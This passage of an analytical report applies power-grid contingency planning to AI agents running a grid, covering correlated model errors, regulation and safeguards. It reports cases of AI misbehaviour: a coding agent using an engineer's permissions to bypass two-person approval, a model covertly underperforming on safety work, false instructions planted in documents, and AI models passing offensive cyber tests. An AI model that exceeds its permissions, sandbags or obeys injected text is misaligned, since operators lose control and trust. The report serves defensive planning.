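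$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

Thirty answers from one model are therefore equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models are equivalent to 1.65. In the most favourable of the four data sets, where different models had a correlation of 0.368, thirty answers from different models are equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

Results are similar in programming. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 contest problems in five programming languages, then let groups of five programs vote on each test. Voting raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, but independent failures would have raised it to about 95%. Groups from a single model achieved 24% of the possible gain, and mixed groups achieved 44%. Changing the prompt made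 almost no difference, so a utility cannot get an independent second opinion by giving the same model different instructions.

Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs at the largest permitted size. The average score for overlap beyond chance was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the score grows with the number of tests and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. Some difference probably remains after correcting for this, which is a problem because a utility needs its backup most in unusual conditions.

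### Changing the model or the developer

Using a backup model from another developer helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, against 13% for guessing. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' errors again correlated strongly.

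After allowing for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed more often than two from different companies, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Most of the agreement therefore remains when the companies differ. Company names are also an unreliable guide to which models will fail together. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

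These percentages overstate the danger in one respect, because a well-written exam question includes a wrong answer that tempts both people and models. They also don't measure how often both models are wrong. That rate matters more for an operator and its spare than whether they make the same mistake, since two different bad commands can both cause an outage.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) measured joint failure directly by repeating the 1986 experiment with AI. Five coding agents, running 23 models in total, wrote 48 acceptable versions of the missile program. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The specification called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents used the circle that passes through all three.

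Twenty-one of the versions failed at least once. Among these, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents (55%). The difference is small, and the same-agent pairs include some in which a single model wrote both versions in different languages.

Ron and colleagues consider their results strong evidence for voting, because groups of three failed on 131 inputs on average, while single versions failed on 387. But one very poor version caused more than half of the single-version failures, and without it the single-version average would have been about 173. Voting reliably overrode that version, but some groups of three still failed on 419 inputs because at least two members had the same fault.

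Combining models that produce text differently reduces errors a little further. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models from 20 providers produce text by measuring how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. They then formed groups of five models that differed as much as possible and had each group vote on the answers to ten sets of test questions. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups.

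### Whether stronger models agree more

The evidence on stronger models conflicts. On the Helm leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two average models did. This was six times the effect of having the same developer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, however, having the same developer had a slightly larger effect than accuracy.

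Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion for 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. Their measure starts from the observed agreement *c*obs and removes the agreement *c*exp expected of two independent models with the same accuracies:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

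A score of 0 means that the models agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree completely. The score rose with the models' accuracy, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming, where the strongest models shared fewer failures with other models. In one set of failures they inspected, four models wrote most of the programs that ran out of time, and the strongest models wrote none. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. A strong model can avoid a common programming mistake, but on a multiple-choice test its few remaining errors may fall mostly on questions with a tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would also make strong models seem to share errors, because two models that both answered correctly would be marked wrong in the same way.

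Two stronger models can both be wrong less often than two weaker ones, even if the stronger models agree more. For yes-or-no decisions, if two models have the same error rate, *κ* works much like the beta factor. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time with a *κ* of 0.2 are both wrong 2.8% of the time. Two better models that are each wrong 2% of the time with a *κ* of 0.5 are both wrong only 1% of the time. But the spare in the better pair catches only about half of its partner's errors, compared with 72% in the weaker pair. As models improve, a utility may therefore get less and less benefit from paying for a second one.

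The same similarity makes a model less reliable when it only checks another's work. When Goel and colleagues asked models to grade free-text answers, the graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a more accurate Llama model's.

### What different models still share

According to Ghanem, two models can share training data, a parent model, the developer's training methods, and the tools and instructions around them. Choosing a backup from a different developer removes only some of this overlap, since most developers train on much of the same public text. If both models search the same documents, a false or malicious passage can mislead both.

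In a control room, both models would probably also use data from the same state estimator, run in the same cloud region and send commands through the same software. These shared dependencies can matter more than any difference between the models. If the data feed is wrong 0.1% of the time and both models act on it, that alone makes them fail together as often as in the beta-factor example. A utility that already has two models may gain more from a second set of measurements than from a third model.

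### Backups of another kind

| Backup | What it may share with the AI operator | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model | Almost everything except the computer | Computing and electricity |
| Model from another developer | Training text, data feed, cloud host, tools | A second contract, and new tests after every update |
| Fixed rules in ordinary software | Data feed, model of the grid | Engineers' time; sometimes blocks a correct action |
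| Physical interlock | Very little | Equipment and inspections at each site; stops only a few specific actions |
| Trained people | Data feed, alarms, and the AI's opinion if they see it | Salaries and drills; slow response |

A physical interlock makes a dangerous action impossible, such as connecting a live line to the ground. It needs no judgement and no data from the control room, so it has few ways to fail together with a language model. Nuclear plants follow the same principle by combining control rods, boron in the cooling water and a concrete containment building, as Bishop describes.

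Fixed rules cover more situations than interlocks, but Ghanem stresses that they provide independence only for the kinds of fault they test for. A rule that rejects any command that would overload a line cannot detect that someone entered the wrong rating for that line. Rules can also share flaws, as the zone 3 relays did in 2003.

People are the most flexible backup but also the most expensive. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five employees, since a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works roughly 1,800. People also lose their independence easily. Ghanem points out that someone who reads the AI's answer before forming a view is no longer an independent check. For decisions that can wait a few minutes, operators could record their own answer before seeing the AI's.

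Writing *N* versions of a program by hand costs about *N* times as much as writing one, but language models have greatly reduced that cost, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Running several models all day still takes computing power, energy and cooling. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, suggest adding checks when the risk is high and reducing them when it is low. This would save money, but the utility would have to recognise danger in time, which FirstEnergy failed to do in 2003.

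Two models can be more useful when they must agree than when one operates and the other is a spare. Swedish railways ran two separately written signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the lights red whenever their results differed. By Bishop's arithmetic, if each program independently has a 90% chance of being free of faults, at least two of three programs are fault-free 97% of the time. A pair that stops on disagreement is safe 99% of the time.

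A pair of models needs a safe state to fall back on when they disagree, and a grid can't just stop the way a train can. During routine switching, it is usually safe to refuse the command and call a person. During a shortage like the one in Texas in 2021, waiting can be dangerous, so the fallback should be a fixed rule that sheds load.

### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments tested whether AI models make the same errors while running a power grid or any other physical system. Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. Tieman and Markou leave agents that use tools to future work, but note that an agent's output becomes its next input, so a bias that several models share could grow with each step. The GridMind experiment had no reference answer, so nobody could tell whether the models that agreed were right or wrong. The strongest models of late 2026 are also newer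 than those in these studies.

A utility could measure shared errors on a simulated grid. It would give two models the same 10,000 scenarios, including storms, false readings and lines already out of service, and record the scenarios in which each leaves the grid unsafe. If each model fails on 100 of them, there should be about one joint failure if the failures are independent, and about eleven if *β* is 0.1. Ghanem proposes a similar test for a model that reviews an operator model's work, comparing how often the reviewer misses the operator's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from an unrelated source. If it misses 30% of the operator's mistakes and 10% of the unrelated ones, the operator's mistakes go undetected three times as often as they would if the two models failed independently.

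Such tests can reveal strong dependence, but they cannot prove independence between very reliable models. If two independent models each fail once in 10,000 scenarios, they would be expected to fail together once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software requires. For AI models, the scenarios would also have to resemble emergencies that have not happened yet.

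## Binding standards, and a contingency plan for a utility run by AI agents

No NERC standard requires a utility to test whether its AI models fail together. NERC's rules for the rest of the grid used to be voluntary too, and Congress made them binding only after the 2003 blackout.

### How the grid's rules gained force

Utilities founded NERC in 1968, after the 1965 blackout, and for almost forty years its operating policies were voluntary. A company that broke them risked little more than criticism from its neighbours. Investigators found that several violations contributed to the 2003 blackout, but NERC could not fine anyone. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reported estimates that the blackout had cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Its top recommendation was that compliance be "made mandatory with substantial penalties for non-compliance".

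In August 2005 Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. That section lets FERC certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and the first 83 standards became mandatory in June 2007. A draft standard must pass an industry ballot and then be approved by NERC's board and FERC. FERC can order NERC to address a problem and can reject the result, but it cannot write the standard itself. The companies that must obey the rules therefore have a large say in them, which keeps the rules practical but slows their adoption.

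FERC also approves the terms of enforcement. When FERC (2026) accepted 11 revised cybersecurity standards in March, it approved their risk factors, which rate how much harm a violation could do, and their severity levels, which rate how far a company fell short. Both affect the penalty. The maximum penalty was originally $1 million a day for each violation, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $1.5 million. Florida Power & Light paid $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

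More than 1,800 companies and other bodies keep evidence that they comply with over 100 standards, according to NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a 2024 submission to the Department of Energy. Six regional organisations check this evidence, in full or by sampling, and normally audit the main grid operators every three years.

Companies must also report serious disturbances, usually within a day. After a protection system opens a breaker, the system's owner has 120 days to determine whether it operated wrongly. If the system did, the owner must keep investigating until it finds the cause or formally declares that it cannot. Nobody has a comparable duty to explain an AI operator's wrong actions.

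### Ten years from an event to a rule

In August 2016 a wildfire in southern California caused short circuits on power lines, and solar plants producing about 1,200 megawatts stopped supplying the grid. NERC published its findings in June 2017. The standard PRC-030-1 now requires owners of solar, wind and battery plants to investigate unexpected losses of output like this one and correct the cause. It took effect on 1 October 2026, more than ten years after the fire.

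The formal steps were fairly quick. NERC (2026) recorded 31% support for a draft in July 2024 and 71% for the final version that September. NERC filed the standard in November, and FERC approved it in February 2025, giving owners 19 months to prepare. Most of the delay came before these steps, while NERC relied on alerts and guidelines. FERC did not order binding standards for these plants until October 2023.

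Rules for data centres are moving faster. NERC formed its task force on large loads in October 2024, three months after data centres in Virginia disconnected together (Lauby, 2026, *NERC Large Load Actions*). NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted such losses. Patel reported that NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November 2026, 28 months after the disconnection. FERC's deadline probably explains much of the difference in speed.

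Even 28 months is long enough for an AI developer to replace a model several times. At the pace of PRC-030-1, a rule prompted by an AI failure in December 2026 would take effect in early 2037. A standard that set limits for particular kinds of model would be out of date by then. The approach in PRC-030-1 seems more durable because it requires an investigation of every unexpected loss, whatever equipment caused it.

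### The guidance on AI in control systems

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

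They advise companies to record a known good state, so that staff can tell when a system no longer matches it and restore the system from a backup. This works for software but is harder for a grid, because switch positions that were safe at noon may overload a line at six. A utility can return an AI operator's program to yesterday's version, but it has to check switch positions against current grid conditions.

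The agencies also want companies to set thresholds at which control returns to non-AI systems. They give no figures, and choosing what to measure may be harder than choosing the number. In a teaching example from *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for Texas RE (Dziho, 2026), a model had to identify which nodes in a small network were at risk of abnormal voltage. Its accuracy was 84%, but it missed five of the 21 nodes at risk and raised false alarms on two of the 24 normal ones.

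Nodes at risk would be much rarer on a real grid. If they made up 1% of 10,000 nodes, a model with the same error rates would find 76 of them, miss 24 and raise 825 false alarms. Only about one alarm in twelve would be correct. The model's accuracy would be about 92%, while a program that never raised an alarm would score 99%, so a utility that set its threshold by accuracy would prefer the program that detects nothing. CISA and its partners tell companies to compare false alarms with how often real problems occur. A utility should also set a separate limit for missed dangers.

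The agencies recommend setting points at which a person must intervene when an AI system is changing control logic. A safety limit, a reading from another sensor or a change in the equipment's state could trigger this intervention. The AI should have its own identity in the logs, separate from that of any person or ordinary machine. This takes little effort and might have helped settle the dispute over Kiro, the Amazon coding agent that worked with an engineer's permissions.

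Emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI, and contracts should let the company switch off AI features itself. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills needed to take over.

Most of this advice is sound, but it suits AI advisers better than AI operators. Both detailed examples are about predicting when equipment will need maintenance. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving outside systems lasting access to the network, but an AI operator that runs in the cloud needs that access to send commands. They offer no staffing figures and no method for planning for the loss of a model that many systems share. The guidance is also voluntary, so a utility may ignore it.

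### What binds an AI operator now

According to a post on Energy Central, NERC's cybersecurity standards neither permit nor forbid AI, mostly because they predate generative AI. Other standards apply indirectly. For example, a utility that fails to correct an overloaded line violates them whether an AI agent or a person was in charge. NERC also requires certified people to staff transmission control desks, so a utility could not legally leave those desks to AI agents alone.

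These standards cover only the high-voltage grid, because section 215 excludes local distribution. State regulators have authority over an agent that switches neighbourhood lines. New York's new reporting duty lets the state learn which systems exist but doesn't limit what they may do.

NERC's latest proposals mention AI only as an electricity customer. The definitions that PJM (2026) presented in September cover sites for AI training and deployment as well as cryptocurrency mines. Dziho rated AI a moderate risk for the Texas grid and advised utilities to fit it into NERC's existing framework.

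In its 2024 comments, NERC was more hopeful about AI in operations than CISA was a year later. It suggested that AI could adjust protection settings automatically and let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. NERC called these views preliminary, and some of the information behind its list of uses came from AI. The suggestions conflict with the later guidance because protection settings are safety decisions, and a control room staffed by junior operators would struggle to take over when the AI failed.

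The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further. It classes AI that serves as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk and requires logging and human oversight. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

One argument against a binding American standard is that too few AI operators exist to show what it should contain. This justifies waiting to set technical limits, but not postponing a duty to report and investigate wrong actions, because regulators would need those reports to set the limits well.

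### An invented utility with 40 agents

The utility in this example and its figures are invented. The utility has eight areas with five AI agents in each. The 30 agents in areas 1 to 6 run on model A, and the 10 in areas 7 and 8 run on model B. The agents switch equipment, adjust voltages and respond to alarms without waiting for approval. Each handles 7 jobs an hour and could handle 10. Of the 35 jobs an hour in each area, 14 are urgent.

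Four certified operators are on duty at any time. One operator can supervise up to four areas whose agents are working normally. An area without agents needs two operators, who do only the urgent jobs. Off-duty colleagues take up to 90 minutes to arrive.

The plan passes a contingency if agents or people are handling the urgent jobs in every area within 15 minutes. This is half the 30-minute maximum NERC sets for correcting the most dangerous violations on a real grid.

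| Contingency | What is lost | What takes over | Minutes | Operators needed | Result with four on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | A fifth of one area's agents | The area's other four agents | 1 | 2 | Pass |
| One area's data feed | Five agents, which stop without readings | Two operators with a separate feed | 10 | 4 | Pass, with nobody to spare |
| The login credential that all agents share | All 40 agents | The same agents, with a new credential | 30 | 16 until then | Fail |
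| Model A | 30 agents in six areas | Operators called in from home | 90 | 13 | Fail |

When one agent fails, the other four in its area handle 8.75 jobs an hour each, which is within their capacity. Any safeguard that suspends agents for unusual activity has to allow for this increase. When a data feed fails, two operators run the affected area and the other two supervise the remaining seven areas.

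The loss of model A leaves six areas without agents. Those areas need twelve operators, and a thirteenth has to supervise areas 7 and 8, which model B runs. The four people on duty can supervise model B's areas and fully staff only one of the other six.

Calling in more staff would not solve a long outage. Four desks open around the clock require about 20 employees. Thirteen desks on 12-hour shifts need 26 people a day, even if nobody takes a day off. Yet a planner who tested the 40 agents one at a time would find that the utility passed every test.

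### Why losing a whole model is credible

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to disable both models for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

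The government cited national security. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and disagreed that it justified a withdrawal. A utility could not have predicted the withdrawal from its own tests, because both models still worked.

The models came back in stages. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that the government had first approved some access to Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026), 19 days after the order. Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter, and Anthropic said it would redirect blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to the Free Press Journal. A utility would have had to retest the restored model and would have needed to know what its agents would do if a different model answered partway through a switching plan.

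A sceptic could reply that this happened once, to very new models, and that a cautious utility would use older ones. Anthropic's other models did stay available throughout. A model that runs on the utility's own computers is also safer, because its developer cannot switch it off remotely. A government could still forbid its use.

But a utility cannot easily judge which models are at risk. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had not published its framework for advanced AI models, so it was unclear which models the framework covers. The framework is officially voluntary, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls it voluntary "in name only".

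One withdrawal is too little evidence to estimate how often this will happen. But N-1 does not require an estimate. It requires only that a single event could cause the loss, and in this case one letter was enough to cause it. The utility should therefore list the loss of a model among its ordinary contingencies, rather than among the extreme events that TPL-001 only requires planners to study.

### The repair and its cost

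The shared credential is easy to fix. The utility gives each area its own, with a different expiry date, and makes sure all eight keep working if the central login service fails. Losing one credential then stops five agents and requires four operators, the same as losing a data feed. The work might take an engineer a few weeks.

For model A, the utility could hire enough people to run the six areas by hand. That means staffing nine more desks around the clock, which would take about 44 employees. At $200,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $8.8 million a year. They would have little to do on most days and would need regular drills to stay in practice.

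A cheaper repair is to mix the models within each area. The utility moves ten agents from model A to model B, leaving 20 on each. Four areas get three agents on A and two on B, and the other four get two on A and three on B. If model A becomes unavailable, every area keeps at least two agents. Two agents can handle 20 jobs an hour, which covers the 14 urgent ones, and a fixed rule postpones whatever they cannot do. If each operator supervises two areas instead of four while agents are short, the four on duty are enough. The transfer takes about five minutes, so the plan now passes for the loss of either model.

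It does not yet survive a second loss. If one of the two remaining agents in an area fails, the last one can handle only 10 jobs an hour, and two operators must take over that area. The utility then needs six operators in all, so it should call in two more people as soon as it loses the first model, the readjustment that N-1-1 allows.

Postponed work is a bigger problem in a long outage. With only model B running, the eight areas postpone 80 of their 280 jobs an hour. Over 19 days the backlog would reach about 36,500 jobs, and some would have become urgent. Twelve extra agents on model B would bring each area up to four agents, enough to do all its work. If they started within a day, the backlog would peak at no more than 1,920 jobs, and the agents' spare capacity of 40 jobs an hour would clear it within two more days.

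The utility has to reserve this computing capacity in advance, because when a popular model disappears, its other users will be looking for replacements at the same time. In June 2026 there were even fewer replacements to choose from, because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

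| Item | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|
| Reserve capacity for 12 agents on each model, at $25,000 per agent | $600,000 |
| Eight more area tests for each round of updates, four rounds a year, at $25,000 per test | $800,000 |
| Total | $1.4 million |

The extra tests are necessary because each area now uses two models instead of one. At these prices, mixing the models costs less than a sixth as much as hiring.

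The saving depends on the two models not failing together. They should come from different developers, since the June order removed two Anthropic models at once. Ideally, one should run on the utility's own computers, though that hardware would add to the cost. If both models failed, the utility would still need 16 operators and would miss the 15-minute limit, so it also needs a call-in plan and simple local controls that can hold the grid steady until people arrive.

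The repair also depends on how much work is urgent. Two agents can handle 57% of an area's normal load, so the plan fails if the urgent share is higher. The utility could test this by switching off model A on a mild day, with extra staff present, and timing the transfer. It should repeat the drill in conditions closer to a storm, when more jobs will be urgent.

Mixing the models makes one kind of failure worse. A fault that made model B send wrong commands could affect only two areas in the original layout, but could affect all eight after the repair. The utility therefore needs to limit how much equipment each model can switch across all areas within a few minutes, in addition to limiting switching within each area.

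## Where the comparison between grids and AI operators breaks down

The invented utility's contingency plan mostly covers agents that stop running. Agents can also fail while they keep running, and they differ in other ways from the lines and generators for which engineers developed N-1. Some of these differences are serious, but others are smaller than they first seem because real grids are less orderly than the comparison implies.

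### Agents that stay in service and act wrongly

When a power line fails, it stops carrying power, and meters on neighbouring lines register the change. A faulty AI agent, by contrast, may keep running, pass its health check, and send a correct message to one agent and a false one to another. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in which generals besieging a city must agree on a plan by messenger even though some are traitors.

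Suppose *n* agents must agree on a command by exchanging messages, and up to *f* of them may be faulty. They cannot wait for every reply, because a faulty agent may never send one, so they have to be able to decide after *n* − *f* replies. But the *f* missing agents may be sound ones with slow connections. In that case all *f* faulty agents are among those that replied, along with only *n* − 2*f* sound ones. The sound replies must outnumber the faulty ones:

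$$n-2f>f \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge 3f+1$$

Four agents can therefore tolerate one faulty member, and seven can tolerate two. A utility can tolerate *f* faulty agents with only 2*f* + 1 in total if all agents send their votes directly to one trusted device, such as a controller at the breaker, and every working agent's vote arrives in time. A faulty agent then cannot send different votes to different agents.

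Both rules fail when agents share errors, because *f* counts every faulty agent, whatever the cause. If each agent is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, two or more agents out of four are wrong at once about 0.06% of the time, and three or more out of seven about 0.003% of the time. If a tenth of each agent's errors instead come from a cause that affects them all, the figures rise to 0.15% and 0.10%, so the three extra agents help very little. The agents also vote unanimously when they share an error, which makes the log look reassuring.

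Grids also have parts that act wrongly. Relays sometimes open healthy lines, and in Texas a frozen sensing line gave a false reading that shut down a coal unit. Planners test the consequences of some of these errors without considering the cause. For example, TPL-001 requires them to simulate a line opening without a fault.

The same method works for an AI operator if something limits what it can do. An agent that can open any of 200 breakers could open 2.5 billion sets of five. If a separate controller stops it after two breakers, only 20,100 combinations remain, and a program that solves 30 cases a second could test them all in about 11 minutes. Wrong voltage settings and failures to act would need their own limits and tests.

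### Simulating a grid and simulating an agent

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force spent thousands of hours fitting its model of more than 43,000 nodes to measurements from 14 August 2003. On five important lines around Cleveland and Akron, the calculated loads differed from the measured ones by 0.2% to 3.6%. Investigators could then put a failed generator back into the model, or remove a working one, and trust the result.

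No comparable equations predict an agent's next command from a description of its situation. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputing and communication networks. It reports the same gaps in all four fields, including no standard tests for trustworthiness and no safety guarantees that hold under attack or in unfamiliar conditions.

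A utility's engineers can give a copy of an agent the same simulated emergency a thousand times and count its mistakes, whereas they can't repeatedly black out a real grid to study the effects. The count helps show how reliably the agent handles that emergency, but it may be a poor guide to how the agent would handle a different one, or even the same one with differently worded alarms.

The simulation of the 2003 blackout also had limits. Once the cascade began, the investigators had to calculate 240 steps for each second of grid time. By the final report, they had matched events only up to 16:10:40, five seconds before the Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid. The task force warned that it might never be possible to fully prove its theories about the fastest events. Electricity Forum's *In Big Blackout, Hindsight Is Not 20/20* noted that some companies had not submitted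 complete data.

A good model is also of little use if it is given the wrong assumptions. FirstEnergy's study for summer 2003 assumed that every transmission line would be in service and that only the Davis-Besse nuclear plant would be out. By mid-afternoon on the day of the blackout, three more of the company's generating units were out.

More importantly, no power-flow model included the people in the control room. The investigators could calculate how losing a line would affect voltage in Cleveland, but no such calculation could show that operators would discount telephone warnings for an hour and a half. An AI operator takes over work that engineers could never simulate well, so it is fairer to compare it with a control-room crew than with a transmission line. Utilities manage crews through training, certification and limits on authority, but a crew's mistakes do not usually recur in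 every control room at once, as an AI operator's could.

### Memory

"The bulk power system has no memory," the task force wrote, meaning that whether the grid can survive the next loss depends only on its present loads, voltages and frequency, not on an unusual voltage an hour or a month ago. Operators can therefore assess the grid from a fresh snapshot every five minutes.

An agent has to be assessed over time, not just from a snapshot of the grid. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a loop in which an agent observes, reasons, acts, updates its memory and starts again, so errors can accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches a mistake, it completes a 20-step switching plan correctly only 82% of the time. An error can also persist after the task ends. For example, an agent might record in the morning that a line is out for maintenance and still plan around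 the outage that evening, when the line is back in service, because nobody corrected the entry.

Xing and Lin recommend shared memory, so that agents start from the same knowledge and produce consistent results. This would help agents coordinate, but one false entry would then cause errors in all of them. A utility could reduce the risk by sharing only entries that a person or a separate measurement has confirmed.

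The task force's phrase is true of the grid's electrical state but not of its equipment. According to the task force's report, a transformer at AEP's South Canton substation ran severely overloaded on eleven days in the summer of 2002, which cut its remaining life by an estimated 30%. AEP replaced it the following winter. Engineers have to track this kind of history separately because they cannot infer it from the day's voltages.

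An agent's notes are easier to inspect than the insulation inside a transformer. Staff can read, save or erase them. A utility could also restart each agent at every shift change with a handover note that a person has checked, but the restart would not remove habits the model acquired in training. Tests should also include agents near the end of a long shift, with a day's worth of notes, since they may behave differently from a freshly started copy.

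### Distance

At 16:09:05 on 14 August 2003, power flows jumped on New York's borders with PJM, Ontario and New England. The change was largest on the PJM border and smallest on the New England one, which lay outside the direct path of the surge. Electrical disturbances generally weaken as they spread, and this was one reason the blackout stopped where it did.

A bad instruction does not weaken as it spreads, because every copy is identical. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from Australia's science agency CSIRO, point out that failures involving AI may spread through shared models, software and data. A map of physical connections would not show these routes. For example, two utilities on different continents could install the same faulty update on the same night.

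But engineers can isolate AI agents from one another in software, and the boundaries can be sharper than any on a grid. A power surge spreads across all the lines that remain connected, while an update cannot reach an agent with no link to the update server. Regional boundaries contained most of the damage from Amazon's outage in October 2025. A utility could likewise deploy a new model in one area for a week, then in two more, then in the rest.

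A staged release catches faults that appear in ordinary work. It would miss a fault that appears only in a severe storm if the storm comes after every area has the update. Changes to shared documents need the same caution, since an edit to the procedures manual can alter the behaviour of every agent that reads it.

Distance also does not protect a grid from every common cause of failure. The power plants that froze in Texas would have failed together even if no power line had connected them.

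### Safeguards that depend on the operator

Protective relays do not depend on the control room, so they kept working in 2003 while FirstEnergy's alarms and servers were down. A software safeguard, however, may share a computer, model or login with the agent it is supposed to restrain. Similarly, Amazon's agent Kiro had an engineer's broader permissions, so it bypassed the usual two-person approval.

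Thapa and colleagues recommend what they call bounded deployment, which combines narrow permissions, controlled access to tools, isolation, a way to reverse changes, and human approval. These protections are sensible, but they could all depend on one identity service. To test whether a safeguard is independent, engineers could shut down the agent's computer, withdraw its credentials, and send a forbidden command from a test account, which an independent safeguard would still block.

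Relays are not fully independent either. A main relay and its backup may share a battery or the instruments that supply their readings. Relays can also have hidden faults, such as a wrong setting that does no harm for years until a heavy current exposes it. A FirstEnergy vice president told the 2003 investigators that the Hanna-Juniper line had opened six times in 2001. The protection itself caused half of these outages, one through a relay failure and two through relay schemes that operated wrongly.

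The relays would remain in place after a utility installed AI operators, which is a good reason to keep agents from changing relay settings. But relays protect equipment, not customers. If an agent cuts off a hospital by opening a healthy line, no relay will operate, because nothing is electrically wrong.

### Deliberate failure

An attacker can search for the two lines whose loss would do the most harm, whereas lightning strikes without regard to the harm it causes. In May 2003 AEP gave FirstEnergy the results of a study of heavy northward power flows. The study had found nine pairs of parts whose loss would probably start a cascade and collapse the voltage across north-east Ohio. If these were the only dangerous pairs among 800 parts, a pair chosen at random would be one of the nine about once in 35,500 tries, but someone who had stolen the study could pick one on the first try.

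AI has made skilled attackers easier to obtain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026).

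Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, at 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. Those conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The runs also tested breaking into a company network, which is different from operating a substation.

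*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in an earlier test, closer to the threat utilities face, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Constantin reported that after the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

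An AI operator also gives attackers a new target. They may not need to break into a substation if they can plant a false instruction in a document that the AI reads.

The agent itself may also be the problem. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, but its November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* found that the model did worse on some safety work without saying so. A monitor that only checks whether agents are running would not detect this, so a utility has to compare the agents' results with independent measurements.

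Grids already face deliberate attacks. In December 2015, attackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian distribution companies, opened breakers remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers. N-1 offers some protection, because spare capacity helps whether a line fails by accident or through an attack. But it is not enough against an attacker who can open many breakers, and planners cannot dismiss a particular combination of failures as unlikely.

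Planners can work out which equipment each account controls and test the most harmful combination of failures it could cause. A limit of two breakers would also restrict anyone who stole the agent's credentials, provided those credentials could not change the limit.

### Failure records

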